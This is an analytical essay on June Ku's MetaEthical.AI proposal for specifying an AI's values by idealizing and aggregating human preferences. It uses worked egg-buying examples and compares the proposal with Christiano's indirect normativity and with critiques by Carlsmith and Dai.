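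## Whether idealizing and combining values gives one answer

After Ku's program determines what Dana wants now, it has to work out what Dana would want after better reflection. The final specification, in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, represents this with a rational utility function that combines the values of all Dana's possible continuations, weighted by "optimality of prescriptions, agential identity and likelihood". Prescriptions are decisions about what to value or how to decide, not ordinary choices such as which eggs to buy. They are optimal when they do as well as possible by Dana's own higher-order criteria.

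Ku had earlier tried to extract the criteria from the brain and operate on them directly, without simulating anyone. In Dana's case, the program would have found the standard about unseen suffering and applied it to Dana's present values. Ku gave this up after deciding that the brain is so messy that "we can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them". But the program has to simulate Dana in particular circumstances, which could themselves influence Dana's values. After enough simulated years, the values might belong to "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion" of Dana. Ku added agential identity to guard against this.

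A small calculation shows how much depends on that score, though neither the numbers nor the choice to multiply the three weights comes from Ku. In continuation A, Dana spends a year among animal rights campaigners and concludes that nobody should keep hens for eggs. In continuation B, Dana reads an article about battery cages and decides to pay more for eggs from uncaged hens.

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight |
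|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.162 |
| A, with a higher identity score | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.171 |

At first B counts for more than A, which has a low identity score because Dana may have changed partly to fit in with the campaigners. But if one of Dana's criteria is to learn from people Dana admires, then much of the campaigners' influence was legitimate. A's identity score might then be 0.95, and A would outweigh B. Dana's values would not flip completely, because the program merges continuations instead of picking the one with the most weight. A's share of the combined weight would rise from 36% to 51%.

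### Bias or taste

The commenter who questioned Ku's definition in 2019 asked how anyone could assess "how unrelated and how much" distortion a change of values involves. Ku answered that rational changes come from satisfying higher-order criteria, while distortions have other causes, such as noise, biases or mere associations. The commenter still couldn't see how to tell the two apart, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste", and the same question arises about the higher-order criteria themselves.

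The commenter also found it strange to measure identity by a lack of distortion, because much of what makes a person unique seems to be their distortions. We normally think of a distortion as a departure from an ideal that is the same for everyone. If so, removing people's distortions should make them more alike rather than more themselves.

Ku replied that the examples were not part of the definition, which counts any change in value "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria" as a distortion, whatever its cause. For the most part, Ku did not believe in norms universal to all agents, but expected human criteria to overlap a lot because of shared evolutionary history, with subtle differences from development and environment. Even a shared norm can keep people different if it takes their current state into account. For example, "Develop the talents you have" would lead a musician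 and a runner to different lives.

Ku's definition does give an answer about tastes that people already have. Suppose Dana likes brown eggs because a grandmother used to serve them. The preference came from an association, but it isn't a distortion, because only a change can be a distortion and Dana had the preference before the simulation started. The simulated Dana keeps it unless one of Dana's criteria calls for giving it up. Whether it is a bias or a taste therefore depends on Dana's standards, not on a universal ideal.

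The answer is less convincing for tastes that people acquire later. Dana's fondness for a brand is part of the starting point if an advertisement produced it yesterday, but a distortion if the same advertisement produces it tomorrow. Coming to love jazz by hearing a lot of it also counts as a distortion, unless the person has a criterion that favors learning from experience. Many people probably have such a criterion, but a vague one. Dana might be unable to say whether a year among campaigners counts as experience or as peer pressure, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.95 in the calculation above.

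Criteria can also conflict. Ku would call a criterion that the person ends up rejecting "more like a prima facie reason that gets overruled" than a distortion, meaning that it counts until something outweighs it. We have to judge a criterion by other criteria, unless it applies to itself. Suppose Dana, whose parents kept caged hens, also believes in staying loyal to one's family's way of life. If Dana's higher-order utility function gives this loyalty a definite weight against the standard about suffering, the program can work out which one prevails. If it doesn't, and each standard favors itself, Dana has no further standard to settle the conflict. Some continuations then favor loyalty and others favor the standard about suffering, and the social welfare function merges them. The program still produces one answer, but whoever chose the social welfare function has partly determined it.

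### Would it be better to let the person work it out?

In 2021 a commenter asked Ku to compare MetaEthical.AI with the proposal in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term Christiano took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Ku's proposal also fits this description, but Christiano's leaves much more for the idealized person to work out.

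Christiano summarized the proposal in *formalizing value extrapolation*. We take an emulation of a human, put it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources, and adopt whatever values it eventually decides on. The emulated human could build a pleasant place to live, create a community of colleagues and spend as long as necessary on philosophy. The AI would not have to run this simulation, only reason about what it would produce. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

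The 2021 commenter liked that Christiano's design was more agnostic about metaethics, and was not very convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. Christiano doesn't need to define in advance what counts as a distortion, because the simulated person can think about that.

Ku replied that Christiano's proposal would simulate the entire person, including their biases. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also never overcome their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in such strange circumstances, or gradually become different people. Clever mechanisms might reduce these risks, but to Ku they looked like "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input". Ku was not willing to trust any human's morality when the stakes were so high, since even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight.

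Readers of Christiano's post had raised similar worries in 2012. One imagined spending a lifetime in a box to answer a single moral question, becoming mentally ill after ten years, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Early choices about the environment could also affect every later choice, so a small difference at the start could lead to very different values. Christiano expected the person to begin by making the environment pleasant, but agreed that their values could change in other ways. For instance, people who discovered they were hypothetical might come to care more about hypothetical people. Another reader pointed out that a selfish simulated person might tell the AI to serve the simulation instead of living humans. Ku's program could have the same problem if a simulated Dana's "I" refers to the simulation.

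Ku was right about the risks but overstated the difference between the two designs. Ku told the commenter that it was cleaner to understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that, "not the entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain". Yet Ku had already given up on extracting the criteria because the brain was too messy, and the program also simulates whole people, including Danas who go mad or become spiteful. It gives those continuations little weight, whereas Christiano relies on the simulated person to notice and prevent such changes. Ku's method is safer if the weights are right, but no simulated Dana can correct them if they are wrong. Christiano's simulated person could at least read the objections and try another method.

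### People who do not want to reflect

The same commenter raised the possibility that people's "fundamental norms" do not determine their moral views, and that status games, in which they compete for other people's esteem, may matter a great deal. Many people may be in games that make them want to "freeze" their moral views against further reflection, and the commenter asked how Ku's algorithm would handle such people.

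Ku agreed that people's actual moral views don't track correct reasoning from their norms all that well, but didn't see this as a problem for the theory, which avoids the distortions and follows the paths with correct reasoning. Under the theory, a person's conscious desires don't matter much unless the standards they implicitly use in reflection endorse those desires. Suppose Dana would lose friends by questioning the egg industry, and so prefers never to think about hens again. If, by Dana's own standards, people shouldn't hold beliefs only to keep their friends, the program can disregard that preference.

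Ku's answer does not work if the standards themselves endorse freezing moral views. Suppose Dana's strongest higher-order criterion is never to revise the moral views of the community Dana grew up in. A continuation in which Dana reflects and comes to oppose cages violates that criterion, so it scores badly on optimality and probably on agential identity. The program would give most of the weight to continuations in which Dana's views never change. A status game may have instilled the criterion in childhood, but this would not change the result, because it happened before the simulation began.

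Ku guessed that this might be rare because human higher-order utility functions amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after each has been used to correct the other. If that is true of nearly everyone, the wish to freeze usually conflicts with something deeper. Officially, though, the theory only specifies how the AI should find these functions and is neutral about what they contain, so the program would follow the criteria it found even if Ku's guess about human psychology were wrong.

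One could accept that result, since an AI that overrode a person's deepest standards would have to apply someone else's. But it fits poorly with Ku's view that aligning a superintelligence requires "superhuman performance on ethics". A slaveholder in 1800 who was fundamentally committed to preserving the social order might keep that commitment after idealization. Because Ku rejects universal norms, the program has no independent standard for judging that to be a mistake.

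### Can the theory correct itself?

Ku sympathized with the worry that an AI with a built-in metaethical theory might be brittle, and suggested addressing it through metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. One could use the theory of meaning to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the AI. Adding the metaethics might extend the check to cases where we ought to revise our concept. Ideally, the AI's theory would need only an adequate starting point and would eventually revise itself into the correct one. Ku would still want the AI to show its work, and would test it on unrelated philosophical problems.

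Self-correction would answer much of the commenter's worry if it worked, but Ku offered it as a hope, with no procedure. The first check also relies on Ku's own theory of meaning. If that theory is wrong about what Dana means by "ought", the check may show a match that doesn't exist. Calling the starting point "adequate" also assumes that applying the theory can reveal its own mistakes. A theory that gives no weight to Dana's unguided changes of mind might also give no weight to the changes that would lead Dana to reject it.

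Some philosophers question the idealizing approach itself. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. The essay addresses this view in general and is not a reply to Ku. Carlsmith had treated the view as something like a best guess, but found problems of circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity", and concluded that without strong empirical assumptions it is ill-suited to provide an authoritative standard of value.

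Ku's program partly answers the indeterminacy objection because it merges all the continuations instead of choosing one ideal Dana. But the problem returns with the weights. If idealized Danas choose how to score agential identity, the campaigner and the article reader might choose different scores. The passivity objection is harder for Ku to answer. Carlsmith argues that you cannot forever try to approximate the self you would become, and must actively create yourself, often here and now. Suppose Dana's criteria rank two ways of life equally, and Dana commits to one. On Carlsmith's view, this could be a way of making a value one's own. But it seems to be a distortion under Ku's definition, since no criterion governed the change, unless Dana has one that endorses such commitments.

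In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, published in November 2025, Dai warns against overconfidence in metaethical theories. Dai recalls being an intern with no experience of the relevant kind of code breaking and quickly breaking a random number generator that a colleague had confidently designed. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to trust their own inventions. Philosophers rarely get such clear refutations, because a determined defender can accept almost any strange implication. Dai does not single out Ku or discourage new metaethical ideas, but advises against building highly consequential systems that depend on them. This advice would apply to an AI that adopted the goal of Ku's prototype, but not to the prototype itself, which cannot be run.

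Dai's first suggestion is to design AI so that the outcome is acceptable under every plausible metaethical position. Ku's design would struggle to meet that test, because if there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, the AI would find them only if people's criteria required it to look for them. Dai also thinks a breakthrough in metaphilosophy might be worth attempting, though Dai doesn't consider one very likely. This is close to Ku's hope for a self-correcting theory. One reader objected that cryptographers can fall back on well-tested methods, whereas every well-studied metaethical theory has known problems. The objection weakens the comparison with cryptography as a reason to prefer existing theories to Ku's, but the comparison still supports caution about all of them.

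### From many rankings to one

Even if the program idealized everyone perfectly, it would still have to combine their values. One commenter asked how an AI that only ranked outcomes, without assigning them numerical values, would choose between the median outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes.

Suppose the best outcome is cheap eggs from uncaged hens, the middle one is expensive eggs from uncaged hens, and the worst is cheap eggs from caged hens. The AI could support a farming reform that has an even chance of producing the best or the worst, or it could settle for the middle. With the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, the gamble is worth:

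0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The AI should settle for the middle outcome if it is worth 0.7 but gamble if it is worth 0.3. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone cannot determine the choice. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* makes the general point that many sets of utility functions fit the same set of rankings. This gap is serious for an AI because nearly everything it does has an uncertain result.

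"Nice catch," Ku replied, and proposed making the utility functions rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. These rankings can supply the missing numbers. If Dana is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle outcome is worth 0.7 to Dana.

But not every ranking of lotteries works this way. *A simple example of non-VNM total orders* (MacIver, 2013) considers someone who ranks lotteries by their lower median outcome. For this person, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as bad as the worst if the chance of the best is 50% or less, and as good as the best if the chance is higher. No probability makes the gamble as good as the middle outcome, so the method can't assign that outcome a number. Ku would also have to require that the rankings satisfy conditions such as continuity,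 which rules out jumps like this one. The program's rationality tests might do that, but Ku's short reply did not address this.

The commenter also objected that the compromise depends on which outcomes the model treats as distinct (its ontology). If the program merges two outcomes that everyone agrees are the same, the relative distances between people's rankings change. That could move the center of gravity that Ku's social welfare function is meant to find.

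In a simple version, which is not Ku's own rule, the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes they put in opposite orders, and the best compromise has the smallest total distance from everyone's ranking. Dana prefers uncaged eggs to caged eggs to no eggs. A neighbor prefers caged to none to uncaged, and a third person prefers none to uncaged to caged. If the model lists brown and white uncaged eggs separately, although nobody cares about the color, every disagreement about uncaged eggs counts twice.

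| Compromise ranking | Total distance, colors merged | Total distance, colors separate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaged, caged, none | 4 | 7 |
| Caged, none, uncaged | 4 | 7 |
| None, uncaged, caged | 4 | 6 |

The three other possible rankings do worse in both columns. Merging the colors gives a three-way tie, but separating them means the AI should prefer a world without eggs, even though nobody cares about the difference in color.

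Ku answered that the initial version takes the ontology as given, like the rest of the world model. That explains where the list of outcomes comes from, but not why it is the right list for a fair compromise. Two equally accurate models could divide the same world into different outcomes. The complete low-level model that Ku assumes might even distinguish two outcomes by the position of one molecule. Outcomes that can come about in the most microscopic ways would then count the most.

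The change to lotteries could also help here. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) recount the economist John Harsanyi's proof that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine people's preferences is to take a weighted average of their utilities. Listing brown and white eggs separately doesn't change this average, as long as each person's scale doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. But Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue that this approach can overlook how benefits are distributed among people. The average also requires choosing weights. If uncaged eggs are worth 1 to Dana and 0 to the neighbor, and cheap caged eggs are worth 0 to Dana and 1 to the neighbor, the average favors whichever person has the larger weight. Their rankings of lotteries can't determine the weights, because the scale from 0 to 1 is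 a convention, and neither ranking shows how much Dana's whole scale is worth compared with the neighbor's.
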